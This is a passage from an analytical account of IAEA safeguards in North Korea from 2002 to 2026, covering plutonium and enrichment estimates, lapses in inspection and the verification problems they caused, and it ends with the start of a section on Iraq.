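The pond mattered most because it held nearly all of the country's known plutonium. On 24 December ElBaradei said in an IAEA (2002) press release that unless the agency could restore its safeguards measures without delay, it would be unable to give assurance that North Korea was not diverting material to weapons. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Re-Opens Nuclear Facilities, Agency Says* (2002) reported that, according to an agency spokesman that day, the IAEA did not know whether anyone had disturbed the rods. By 26 December ElBaradei had announced, in another IAEA release, that the agency was then unable to verify that there had been no diversion. The agency had no evidence at that point that any rods had left the pond.

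Meanwhile North Korea was preparing to restart the reactor. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002) reported that, according to an IAEA spokeswoman, North Korea had moved about 2,000 fresh fuel rods to a store near the reactor by 27 December, twice as many as the day before. The reactor needs about 8,000.

On 27 December North Korea told the agency to withdraw its inspectors, saying that their job had ended with the freeze. ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement still required their presence. He said in an IAEA release that losing the inspectors as well as the equipment would "practically bring to an end" the agency's ability to monitor the programme or assess its nature. North Korean officials told the inspectors that ElBaradei would get no answer. The IAEA's *News Update on North Korea* (2002) reproduces his remark to CNN that the agency had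 "no clue" what would come next.

The last two inspectors left on 31 December. According to an IAEA account, they had watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors took home all the metal seals the staff had cut, along with the tapes and video cards from 15 cameras. If the seals showed no sign of earlier opening and the recordings showed nothing unusual, the agency could still say with some confidence that the rods had been in the pond on 22 December.

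The report to the Board also listed the steps needed to re-establish "continuity of knowledge". North Korea would have to let the agency put its seals and cameras back at the reactor, pond and reprocessing plant, and measure the nuclear material. New seals alone would have covered only the material present when inspectors attached them.

Because North Korea cut the seals openly, the world knew when it had gained unmonitored access to the fuel, but not what it would do with that access. It could have been preparing to make bombs or trying to frighten the United States into a better deal. ElBaradei said the moves were meant to force more American aid, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002).

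### Satellites, krypton and North Korea's own claims

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. In February the Board found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. For the next four years, outsiders had to infer activity at Yongbyon from a distance.

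Outside observers could follow the reactor fairly well because satellites can photograph the steam that rises from its cooling tower when it runs. American officials confirmed the restart on 27 February 2003, and commercial photographs showed activity in March. The fuel in the pond was harder to follow because the pond was indoors, out of satellites' view. Squassoni (2006), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, reports that satellites detected trucks at Yongbyon in late January 2003 but could not confirm that they were carrying spent fuel to the Radiochemical Laboratory. The trucks could equally have been taking fresh fuel to the reactor.

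In late April South Korea detected smoke from the laboratory. Its presidential spokesman said it was difficult to conclude from the smoke that reprocessing had started, according to *Gov't Confirms Smoke at NK Nuclear Plant* (2003). Cooney quotes a South Korean official in *Spy photo shows North Korea may be reprocessing fuel rods* who said nobody had found the chemical traces or heat that reprocessing should produce.

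Reprocessing leaves a distinctive trace in the air, krypton-85, a radioactive gas that builds up in reactor fuel and escapes when operators dissolve the rods. The gas is hard to contain. The United States probably had detectors in South Korea, at sea and on aircraft, according to the BBC's *North Korea's Intelligence* (2003). On 12 July CNN (2003) reported that American intelligence had picked up traces of the gas and attributed them to reprocessing at Yongbyon. About a week later, according to VOA, the *New York Times* reported that the gas did not seem to come from Yongbyon and that North Korea might have a second plant hidden in the mountains. Squassoni (2006) wrote that the krypton measurements suggested some reprocessing but were largely inconclusive.

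Even a certain detection of krypton-85 would not have shown how many rods North Korea had reprocessed. To estimate that number from a reading, analysts need to know how far the gas travelled, how much the wind diluted it and how much krypton each rod still contained. Krypton-85 loses half its radioactivity in about eleven years, so rods unloaded in 1994 held little more than half their original amount. The BBC article also raised the possibility that North Korea was releasing the gas deliberately to convince the world that it was making plutonium, which might have required dissolving only a few hundred rods.

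North Korea's statements about reprocessing changed from month to month. At talks in Beijing in late April, its delegation told the Americans that it had finished reprocessing the rods, but few believed this, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). PBS NewsHour (2003) reports that it later said it was only "going forward to reprocess" them. In July it told American officials that it had finished on 30 June. Some officials thought it might be bluffing, because satellites had detected no activity at Yongbyon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Secret nuclear plant detected in North Korea* (2003).

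Safeguards normally protect against a state declaring too little nuclear material. North Korea had under-declared in 1992, but in 2003 it had reason to exaggerate, because it wanted its enemies to believe that it had a bomb. Its statements were therefore weak evidence of how much material it had.

### Hecker's visit

In January 2004 North Korea let a small, unofficial American delegation visit its Yongbyon nuclear site. John Lewis, a Stanford scholar of Asia, led the group and brought Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) told a US Senate committee what he had seen in almost seven hours at the site on 8 January.

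The reactor was running. American contractors had packed the fuel rods into 400 steel canisters, about 20 to each, but in the pond building the plates that had locked the canisters in place were gone. Many canisters were missing and many others were open. Hecker was unsure about the closed ones, so his hosts let him pick one at random and opened it under water. It was empty, and he concluded that all the rods were gone.

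One empty canister is weak evidence about the other closed ones, as the sampling formula used by IAEA inspectors would show, but Hecker also saw that many canisters were open or missing. North Korea was trying to prove that the fuel was gone, so it had little reason to hide rods in the pond.

The hosts said that they had trucked the rods to the Radiochemical Laboratory and reprocessed all of them in one campaign, from mid-January to the end of June 2003. The plant handled 375 kg of uranium a day, they said, and normally 110 tonnes a year. The rods contained about 50 tonnes:

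50,000 kg ÷ 375 kg per day ≈ 133 days

50 t ÷ 110 t per year ≈ 0.45 years, or 166 days

The claimed campaign lasted about 165 days, which is consistent with the other figures. But the same people supplied all the figures and could have made them agree. The figures also contradict the April claim. At the daily rate, the plant would have processed some 37 tonnes in the roughly 100 days before the Beijing talks, so North Korea could not have finished by then.

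Hecker found the plant in good repair, and its staff answered his questions about the chemistry competently. He could not confirm whether it had operated in the first half of 2003. His hosts refused to show him the dry storage building where the rods would have arrived, saying that nobody was working there. He thought the rods might be in some other store, though keeping them there would have been a serious safety hazard.

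Finally they brought out two glass jars, which they said held 150 grams of plutonium oxalate powder and 200 grams of plutonium metal. The metal jar felt heavy and slightly warm in a cold building, and a radiation probe registered a count near the box. These observations were consistent with plutonium, but Hecker had no instrument that could identify it or determine its age. The site's director told him, correctly, that dating it would require the ratio of americium to plutonium-241, the same method IAEA inspectors had used on the glove-box wipes in 1992. Without that ratio, Hecker could not rule out that the metal came from the disputed campaigns before 1992 instead of from the 8,000 rods.

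### How much plutonium the rods held

The estimate starts from the mass of the fuel. Fifty tonnes spread over 8,000 rods is about 6.25 kg of uranium per rod. The next factor is burn-up, for which Albright's central figure was 600 megawatt-days per tonne. At about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day:

50 t × 600 MWd/t × 0.9 g/MWd = 27,000 g = 27 kg

That is about 3.4 grams per rod, so a significant quantity of 8 kg would take about 2,400 rods. According to *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, North Korean officials have said they usually discharge fuel at 600 to 700 megawatt-days per tonne, which gives 27 to 31.5 kg.

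Albright's 1994 estimate was 25 kg, plus or minus 8, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a burn-up between roughly 380 and 730. Later estimates were narrower, and *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) put the rods' content at 27 to 29 kg. Nobody had measured the burn-up in between. While the contractors were canning the fuel, North Korea let them and the inspectors weigh each rod and check that it was radioactive, but did not allow the detailed gamma spectra that would have indicated how long the rod had been in the reactor. The narrower range therefore probably reflects growing agreement about how the reactor had run more than new evidence.

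To estimate how much plutonium North Korea had for weapons, analysts must also subtract what was lost in reprocessing. North Korea told the IAEA that almost 30% of the plutonium in its 1990 test had ended up in the waste. A long, steady campaign should lose a smaller share, because stopping and restarting a plant wastes material. The table applies both a small loss and the 1990 loss to three burn-ups, assuming that the plant processed every rod.

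| Burn-up (megawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium in the rods | Separated if 5% is lost | Separated if 30% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18 kg | 17 kg | 13 kg |
| 600 | 27 kg | 26 kg | 19 kg |
| 700 | 31.5 kg | 30 kg | 22 kg |

The plant may not have processed every rod. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005) estimated that North Korea had separated 15 to 28 kg of plutonium, on the judgment that it had reprocessed at least many of the rods. A year later Albright and Brannan, writing for the same institute, raised the lower figure to 20 kg because they were now confident that most of the rods had been reprocessed. They relied on North Korean statements, commercial satellite images and what officials in three countries told them. North Korea could have separated 20 kg by processing every rod and losing a quarter of the plutonium,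 or by processing four-fifths of the rods and losing very little. In the second case, 1,600 unprocessed rods would still be somewhere in North Korea.

Converting kilograms into weapons widens the range again. Albright and Brannan assume 4 to 5 kg per weapon, so 20 to 28 kg would make four to seven weapons. Using the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, the same amount would make two or three. Squassoni's report gives five or six weapons in one passage and six or eight in another.

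Satellite images show a plume over the reactor's cooling tower in January 2005, none in April or June, and a plume again in September, which suggests that the operators had unloaded and replaced the fuel. Albright and Brannan estimated that the reactor made 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year. It would make about 8 kg at full power, so their estimate assumes that it ran at roughly 60 to 85% of capacity. A plume shows that a reactor is running, but not at what power. They could not tell whether North Korea had reprocessed the fuel from 2005, which held up to 15 kg of plutonium. They estimated that North Korea had separated a total of 20 to 53 kg by mid-2006. The lower figure assumes that it had separated none before the freeze and none from the 2005 fuel, and the upper figure is the sum of the maximums for each period.

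### The test of October 2006

North Korea exploded a nuclear device underground on 9 October 2006. The yield was under 1 kiloton, compared with the expected 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2007). The American government announced that it had found radioactive debris, and unnamed officials told the press that the bomb used plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* notes that gas seeping from a test site would be much less informative than solid debris, because xenon-133, one of the likely gases, can also come from a reprocessing plant. Its author guessed that the Americans must have obtained a good sample if they could identify plutonium.

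The test showed that North Korea had separated plutonium and could make it explode, which Hecker had been unable to confirm when he held the jar. It hardly narrowed the estimate of how much plutonium the country had separated. The Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on NK Nuclear Program* reports Hecker's view that North Korea probably had 40 to 50 kg before the test and most likely used about 6 kg. The CIA had long estimated that the country separated 8 to 9 kg before 1992, so a 6 kg bomb could have come entirely from that older stock. The explosion therefore did not prove that North Korea had reprocessed any of the 8,000 rods.

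The 2006 nuclear test also made any future accounting harder, because nobody can weigh plutonium after it has been scattered through rock. Inspectors would have to accept North Korea's figure for the amount in the bomb, or estimate it from the yield and any debris, with an error of perhaps kilograms.

### What a new freeze would have needed

In January 2003, before anyone outside North Korea knew whether the fuel rods had been moved, Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, went through the nuclear programme part by part and worked out how inspectors could restore the freeze. The Nautilus Institute published his paper, *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003).

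He put the spent fuel first. Even if the inspectors found every canister in place and apparently unopened, he expected that confirming this to a high standard would take months, if not years. They could check the canisters' serial numbers against their records and reweigh some of them, since they had recorded the weights of a quarter to a third. They could also look for missing bolts, test whether the canisters still held the argon and oxygen mixture that slowed corrosion, and check whether anyone had disturbed the fine silt on the lids. These checks would not have been conclusive, because North Korea had refused to let inspectors measure the rods' gamma spectra. Without a fingerprint of each rod, inspectors could never be entirely sure that the rods they found were the ones they had left.

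By the time Hecker saw the pond, the rods were gone and these checks were no longer possible. Wolfsthal had estimated that emptying all the canisters would take 40 to 50 days with four working stations, but up to 200 if only one worked well. He expected the operators to empty them at the pond before trucking the rods away, which is broadly what Hecker's hosts described. The claimed campaign fits within the slower estimate if trucks carried each batch to the plant as it came out. A visit in February might still have found most of the rods in the pond.

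Wolfsthal wrote that if the reactor had not restarted, inspectors could watch the operators return the fresh fuel to its store, which was routine work for the IAEA. If it had restarted, somebody would have to unload, cool and can another batch of fuel. The reactor restarted within weeks, in February, which ruled out the simpler option. Wolfsthal also considered sampling the reactor's graphite to recover its history, and reported that some technical experts thought a restart would complicate this method but not ruin it. The later simulation of the Yongbyon reactor supports their view for estimating lifetime production, but not for isolating a single batch from 1989.

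He expected no trouble with the two larger, unfinished reactors, because they were years from completion and inspectors could easily see any construction. Even outsiders could tell whether work was under way. Hecker drove past the 50-megawatt reactor and saw cracked concrete, corroded steel and no cranes. Satellite images from September 2005 and May 2006 show a mobile crane that had not moved.

The reprocessing plant was the hardest part if it had already run. Wolfsthal proposed that inspectors draw up a balance of the fuel still waiting, the material inside the plant, and the plutonium and waste that had come out. This requires access to the waste and close knowledge of the plant's pipes, where a state could divert material. It also requires a starting figure, and the only one was Albright's estimate of 25 kg, plus or minus 8 kg. If inspectors had later measured 21 kg of separated plutonium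 and 3 kg in the waste, the total of 24 kg would have agreed well with that estimate. But North Korea could have kept another 8 kg back, because the true total of 32 kg would also have been within Albright's range. Inspectors could not have used the same plutonium and waste both to measure what the rods had contained and to check whether any was missing.

When inspectors returned in 2007, they could again verify that the plants were shut. The shutdown stopped the stock from growing, but it could not undo the removal of the rods. Wolfsthal had also warned that new waste might end up in the two suspected waste sites and dilute the evidence there about the years before 1992. Hecker's hosts told him that they had mixed the waste from the 2003 campaign with the waste from the 1990 test, but he could not visit the tanks to check. If this was true, the new gap had also damaged the evidence about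 the old one, because any sample from those tanks would now contain residue from 8,000 rods as well as from whatever North Korea had dissolved before the first inspectors arrived.

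## North Korea, 2007 to the present: a partial return and a second expulsion

IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon on 14 July 2007, four and a half years after North Korea expelled them. In February 2007, North Korea had agreed to shut down and seal the site and let the agency verify this. The agreement came out of the Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003 and also included China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to Dawn, North Korea was eventually to disable the site as well, in return for diplomatic concessions and energy aid equivalent to one million tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

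The IAEA worked under what it called an ad hoc arrangement, separate from the safeguards agreement that North Korea had stopped observing. Inspectors were to confirm that certain plants stayed shut, but not to determine how much plutonium North Korea had made. Heinonen notes in his paper for UNIDIR that the arrangement included no verification of nuclear material. In its safeguards statement for 2007, the IAEA therefore reported that it had not implemented safeguards in North Korea and could draw no conclusion. It had drawn none for 2006 either, when it had nobody in the country.

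### What the inspectors monitored

By 17 July the agency had confirmed that five installations were shut. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) describes how the agency then monitored each one.

| Installation | What inspectors found | How they monitored it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication plant | Uranium metal, uranium powder, fuel rods for the 5-megawatt reactor and rod cores for the 50-megawatt reactor | Containment and surveillance, photographs, access to any part of the plant |
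| Radiochemical Laboratory | Uranium solutions and radioactive waste | Containment and surveillance, radiation monitors on key equipment, photographs, access to any part of the plant |
| 5-megawatt reactor | Fuel in the core and a few damaged rods | Containment and surveillance and radiation monitors on the core, the damaged rods and the routes for moving spent fuel |
| 50-megawatt reactor | No construction since 2002 | Photographs and periodic visits |
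| 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon | No construction since 2002 | Photographs and periodic visits |

These measures were suited to detecting further plutonium production, which would have required North Korea to run the reactor, move irradiated fuel along a monitored route and restart monitored equipment at the laboratory. Each step would probably have left a broken seal, a recording or a radiation reading.

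The inspectors also learned that the operators had rebuilt parts of the Radiochemical Laboratory since 2002. The operators now stripped the metal cladding off the fuel mechanically and had added a line that turned plutonium oxide into metal and cast it. In 2004 Hecker could not confirm that the jar he held contained plutonium metal, but the new line made it more likely that the plant could produce some. North Korea told the inspectors that any further work on the metal took place elsewhere, and the arrangement did not cover any such place. The agency listed no separated plutonium among the laboratory's contents, so that material, which mattered most, was outside the arrangement from the start.

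In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei estimated that the monitoring would cost €1.7 million in 2007 and €2.2 million in 2008, including replacement cameras, other equipment, staff and logistics. This averages about €225,000 a month over the roughly 17 months from the inspectors' arrival to the end of 2008. The agency had not budgeted for it, and ElBaradei asked member states for contributions while objecting that verification should not depend on donations. He intended to move the cost into the regular budget for 2009, but the European Union, Japan and the United States were still paying, or had promised to pay, for the work up to the middle of 2009.

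It was a small operation. Dawn reported that six inspectors would leave once the plants were sealed and two would stay at Yongbyon.

From late 2007 American specialists supervised the disablement, which meant removing or damaging equipment so that a restart would take longer. The IAEA had no part in this work, though its inspectors could observe and document it. In the best-known step, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. According to press reports, the United States paid about $2.5 million for the demolition. Outside observers thereby lost their clearest sign that the reactor was running, the plume from the tower. When North Korea restarted the reactor some years later, it used river water for cooling, and analysts had to look for warm discharges instead.

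### The attempt to rebuild the history in 2008

The disablement agreement also required North Korea to declare its nuclear programmes. In May 2008 it gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory, going back to 1986. In June it gave China, which chaired the talks, a declaration of its plutonium.

Such records can be very useful. A reactor's heat output, added up day by day, gives the total energy its fuel has released, and from that analysts can work out the plutonium. If a logbook showed 1,000 days at an average of 15 megawatts, the fuel should have held:

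1,000 days × 15 MW × 0.9 g/MWd = 13,500 g = 13.5 kg

Analysts could then compare this figure with the laboratory's records of the fuel it dissolved, the plutonium it recovered and the waste it stored. Falsifying the records would have required keeping thousands of entries consistent across two plants and two decades, but North Korea had had years to prepare them, and a consistent set could still be false. Only physical evidence could test the records independently. Analysts could check the claimed lifetime production against the reactor's graphite, and the claimed reprocessing against samples of the waste.

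North Korea's declared plutonium total was never officially published. Press reports gave figures from about 30 to 38 kg, perhaps because some counted all the plutonium produced and others only what had been separated. The declaration reportedly put the amount used in the 2006 test at 2 kg. Outside estimates were wider and mostly higher. Albright and Brannan estimated that North Korea had 20 to 53 kg of separated plutonium in mid-2006, and Hecker thought that it probably had 40 to 50 kg before the test and used about 6 kg in it. The declared total was 2 to 20 kg below Hecker's estimate, a gap of up to two and a half significant quantities. Inspectors could not determine whether the bomb had contained 2 kg or 6 kg, because its plutonium could not be weighed after the test.

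American officials also told reporters that analysts had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages. They had earlier reported traces on aluminium tubes that North Korea had handed over to show that it had no enrichment programme. North Korea denied enriching uranium, and the declaration described no such work. The particles did not prove that it had an enrichment plant, because they could have come from second-hand equipment or the clothes of people who had worked elsewhere, and North Korea had dealt with Pakistan's centrifuge suppliers. Like the glove-box smears of 1992, they were evidence of contact with a material but not of its quantity.

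The United States had promised to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but over the summer it insisted that the two sides first agree how to verify the declaration. North Korea replied that it had promised only to submit a declaration at this stage, and it suspended the disablement work in August. In October American negotiators announced an agreement under which experts would visit all declared sites, visit undeclared ones by mutual consent, and use scientific methods including sampling. The United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October.

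A month later North Korea's foreign ministry announced that the written agreement allowed only site visits, checks of documents and interviews with technicians. It argued that anything more would infringe the country's sovereignty. The Americans maintained that their negotiators had reached the agreement on sampling partly in conversation. The six governments met in Beijing in December to put the rules in writing but failed to do so.

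Each side had a strong reason to hold out over sampling. Without samples, the Americans could have checked North Korea's records only against other North Korean records. For North Korea, inspectors' swipe samples had undermined its declaration in 1992, and new samples could also have revealed to an adversary the quality of its plutonium and how much it could make. It presumably also expected that refusing would do it less harm than another unfavourable result, and it had already been removed from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

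### The interruption of autumn 2008

North Korea also used the monitoring to put pressure on the United States. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009) reports that inspectors finished removing their seals and surveillance equipment from the reprocessing plant on 24 September 2008, at North Korea's request, and that North Korea barred them from the plant. On 9 October it barred them from the other installations too, saying it was preparing to restart them. On 13 October, two days after the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, North Korea let the inspectors back in and allowed them to restore their equipment at the reprocessing plant.

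The reprocessing plant had therefore gone unmonitored for 19 days, but North Korea could have separated little plutonium in that time. At the rate the operators had claimed to Hecker, 375 kg of uranium a day, the plant could have processed about 7 tonnes. The available fuel had been in the reactor only from mid-2005 to July 2007. At Albright and Brannan's rate of 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year, the whole 50-tonne core contained 10 to 14 kg, so 7 tonnes would have contained 1.4 to 2 kg.

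North Korea would also have needed to move that fuel out of the reactor building. The IAEA recorded the removal of seals only at the reprocessing plant, and in March 2009 ElBaradei reported that all the rods taken out of the reactor were still under containment and surveillance. Because the fuel and the plant were monitored separately, a gap at the plant alone mattered much less.

The agreement of October 2008 also let the inspectors watch the reactor being unloaded, which they had been denied in 1994. Unloading resumed on 14 October. By measuring rods from chosen positions, the inspectors could have checked the operating records for this core, but the ad hoc arrangement did not provide for measuring nuclear material.

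### The expulsion of April 2009

North Korea launched a long-range rocket in early April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea told the inspectors at Yongbyon that it was ending all cooperation with the agency, and asked them to remove their equipment and leave. An agency spokesman quoted by Nuclear Engineering International said North Korea had also decided to reactivate all its facilities and reprocess the spent fuel.

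On 15 April the inspectors removed every seal and switched off the cameras, according to the IAEA (2009). A diplomat quoted in International Business Times' *U.N. monitors exit plutonium site on N.Korea's demand* said that the team, by then four people, also turned the cameras to the walls. The inspectors left the country the next day. The Washington Times (2009) reported that North Korea had also ordered out four American experts at the plant. Photographs in the IAEA's *April 2009* (2009) show inspectors with the broken seals they brought home.

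North Korean staff had cut the seals in 2002, but in 2009 the inspectors removed them. They could examine each seal before breaking it, which gave the agency a more reliable final record. They knew what was in the pond and the core on the day they left, but nobody had measured the plutonium in the rods, so the baseline was a count of rods and an estimate of their plutonium content.

The IAEA's General Conference noted in 2011 that North Korea had since announced the reprocessing of the fuel and the "weaponization of the extracted plutonium". North Korea said in November 2009 that it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of August. At the rate North Korea claimed to Hecker, reprocessing a full core takes about 133 days, and 133 days from 16 April is 27 August. The claim was therefore physically possible, although North Korea supplied both the rate and the finishing date.

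North Korea tested a second bomb on 25 May 2009, less than six weeks after the inspectors left. Even if the reprocessing plant had started immediately, it could have processed only about 15 tonnes of spent fuel before the test, containing 3 to 4 kg of plutonium. The bomb's plutonium almost certainly came from the older stock, which the 2007 arrangement had never covered. The inspectors' presence had prevented North Korea from obtaining 10 to 14 kg of plutonium for 21 months.

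### The enrichment hall of 2010

In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American group, which again included Hecker, a hall containing what the hosts said were 2,000 gas centrifuges. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235, and can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. The UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) recorded that North Korea had disclosed both the centrifuges and a new reactor under construction.

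The hall was inside the fuel fabrication plant, one of the five installations the IAEA had monitored until April 2009. It held no centrifuges while the inspectors were there. North Korea filled it with centrifuges in the 19 months after they left, which would have been hard to do without earlier practice, so it had very probably built and tested centrifuges elsewhere while the seals at Yongbyon were intact.

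Other evidence also points to an early start. The Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* describes a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, which the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan shipped to Libya in 2001. According to the analysis, the agency concluded in 2011 that the gas "very likely" came from North Korea. In 2001 the Agreed Framework freeze was in force, and inspectors were living at Yongbyon. Their seals on the plutonium plants held, but those seals could not detect uranium work elsewhere.

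The institute estimated that the 2,000 centrifuges could belong to a system of 3,000, capable of making about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. At the same rate, 2,000 would make about 33 kg, containing some 30 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Visitors who walked through the hall could roughly count the centrifuges, but could not tell how well they worked or what enrichment level the operators were producing. The hosts said the enriched uranium was fuel for the new reactor.

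### What the agency reports from outside

Since April 2009 the IAEA has followed the programme through satellite images and open sources. In its 2019 report, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, the agency warned that it could not confirm the operational status or design of the facilities it described, or the purpose of the work in them. It also reported that it had seen no sign of the 5-megawatt reactor operating since December 2018. It inferred that the reactor had been shut down long enough for the operators to change the fuel, but could not see whether they had.

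In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told the Board that the reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle and that reprocessing had probably resumed (UN News, 2025). He later said that the reprocessing plant had run from January to September 2025 (Kumar, 2026, *IAEA chief says N. Korea continues uranium enrichment, voices ‘serious concern’*). Analysts infer such campaigns largely from signs of steam from the heating plant that supplies the laboratory. Both separation and the later waste treatment need steam, which makes it hard to say when separation stopped. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives 4 to 6 kg as a reasonable estimate of the plutonium, though the amount is uncertain.

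Enrichment is harder to see, since a centrifuge plant has no cooling tower and resembles any other large workshop. The agency's work on one new building at Yongbyon shows how much it can learn from images alone. According to an IAEA report of August 2025, covered in Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, construction began in December 2024 and the exterior was finished in May 2025. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) includes images of the frame in March and the finished roof in June. The floor plan visible between those dates has a large central hall with offices along it. This layout resembled that of Kangson, a suspected enrichment site near Pyongyang, so by the summer of 2025 it was reasonable to guess that the building was for enrichment.

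North Korea confirmed this a year later, when Kim Jong Un visited the building in June 2026 and state media published photographs showing centrifuges on both floors. The agency matched the photographs with satellite images and identified the site as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). A cascade is a group of centrifuges linked so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further.

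Financial News (2026) reports that the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges there were, how well they performed or how much they ran, so the possible output varies widely. The original hall's cascades had about 344 centrifuges each. If the new ones are the same size, 28 cascades would hold about 9,600 centrifuges, which at the institute's earlier ratio would make some 160 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or almost six significant quantities. Output could be under 20 kg if only a few cascades are running, or above 160 kg if the machines are newer models. North Korea also chose what to photograph, and it wants its enemies to believe it has a large arsenal.

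The agency has reported further growth since. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* mentions signs that enrichment began in January 2026 in a Kangson annex built in 2024. On 18 November Grossi reported an extension to the original Yongbyon plant. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) says construction began in mid-September and external work was complete by late October. Cyprus Mail's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports that in April he had estimated the programme at a few dozen warheads and described a "very serious increase" in North Korea's ability to make weapons.

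Analysts have used satellite images to date a building to within weeks, but the number of bombs is still an estimate based on assumptions about the equipment inside. North Korea rejects the agency's authority, so nobody can test those assumptions on the ground.

### What a new baseline would take

In 2007 two resident inspectors could confirm that Yongbyon was shut. Establishing a baseline for the whole programme would take much more work. The EU (2026), responding to the agency's latest report, referred to enrichment at Kangson and Yongbyon, the uranium site at Pyongsan, two reactors and the reprocessing plant. Inspectors would also have to account for the weapons. The 50-megawatt reactor that inspectors once visited may no longer be there, since 38 North's analysts report that North Korea has been dismantling it.

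Inspectors could start work at the declared sites fairly quickly, using the approach of 2007, and the agency has had a team preparing for a return since 2017. Establishing what North Korea has made would take much longer, as the case of Romania, also described in Heinonen's paper, suggests. In 1992 Romania itself reported a laboratory-scale reprocessing experiment from 1985 and asked the agency to inspect. The agency first drew its broader conclusion for the country in 2004. Verification did not take up all of those twelve years, because the additional protocol that the conclusion requires did not exist until 1997. But Romania was an easier case than North Korea, because it was cooperating and its undeclared work was tiny.

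For plutonium, inspectors could compare the reactor's graphite with the operating records and the waste. For enriched uranium they would depend mainly on the leftovers. Enriching natural uranium to 90% leaves behind a much larger mass of depleted uranium, which the industry calls tails. If the tails still contain 0.3% uranium-235, the natural uranium needed is:

feed = product × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 × product

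Inspectors could work out how much weapons-grade uranium a plant had made by weighing all the tails and measuring their uranium-235 content. If the plant had made 500 kg, leaving about 109 tonnes of tails, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured content would change the result by about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity.

This works only if North Korea shows inspectors all the tails. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium leaves about 6 tonnes of tails, which fit in a single large storage cylinder. If North Korea hid that cylinder and its records, the remaining records would still balance. Inspectors would have to search well beyond Yongbyon to find it.

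Without the tails, inspectors would have to estimate how long the centrifuges ran. At about 33 kg a year, the original hall, without its later extensions, would have made some 530 kg of weapons-grade uranium over 16 years. If it ran only half the time, or made reactor fuel for half the time, the total would be about 265 kg. The difference is between nine and ten significant quantities, more than the total uncertainty about plutonium in 2006.

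Studies of disarmament in North Korea mostly deal with this by proposing to work in stages. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, proposes in a paper for 38 North that inspectors first apply safeguards to peaceful activities, while North Korea gradually transfers material from its weapons to safeguarded use or disposal. The process would also include checks for undeclared activities. He argues that each step would build trust for the next. The objection is that North Korea could complete several steps honestly and still keep a reserve.

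The alternative is a complete initial declaration, with the right to check it anywhere. The United States demanded roughly this in 2008, and the talks ended over it. North Korea had tested only one bomb by then and has much more to declare now. Nautilus Institute's *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament* finds no comparable case among earlier ones, including Iraq, Iran, Libya and the former Soviet republics that gave up the weapons on their territory.

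According to an article republished by Georgia Tech, inspectors who return to North Korea may still be unable to determine what happened while they were away. They could probably set an upper limit on the plutonium produced, because the reactor's graphite holds a record of its operation. Centrifuges carry no comparable record of everything they have enriched. Inspectors could swipe them for particles to learn the highest enrichment level reached, but estimating the amount of uranium enriched would depend on tails, logbooks and testimony from the plants' operators.

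## Iraq, 1998 to 2004: a four-year gap that could later be checked against the facts

Investigators were eventually able to check outside estimates of Iraq's nuclear programme on the ground, which nobody has yet been able to do for North Korea's. IAEA inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and came back in November 2002. After less than four months of work they reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies then invaded, and American-led investigators searched the sites, read the government's files and questioned its scientists.

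### What inspectors knew when they left

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme with several thousand staff. The UN Security Council ordered the IAEA to find and dismantle it. Over the next seven years, inspectors destroyed or removed the equipment and shipped all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium out of the country. They sealed or tagged items that also had ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools and a stock of high explosives.

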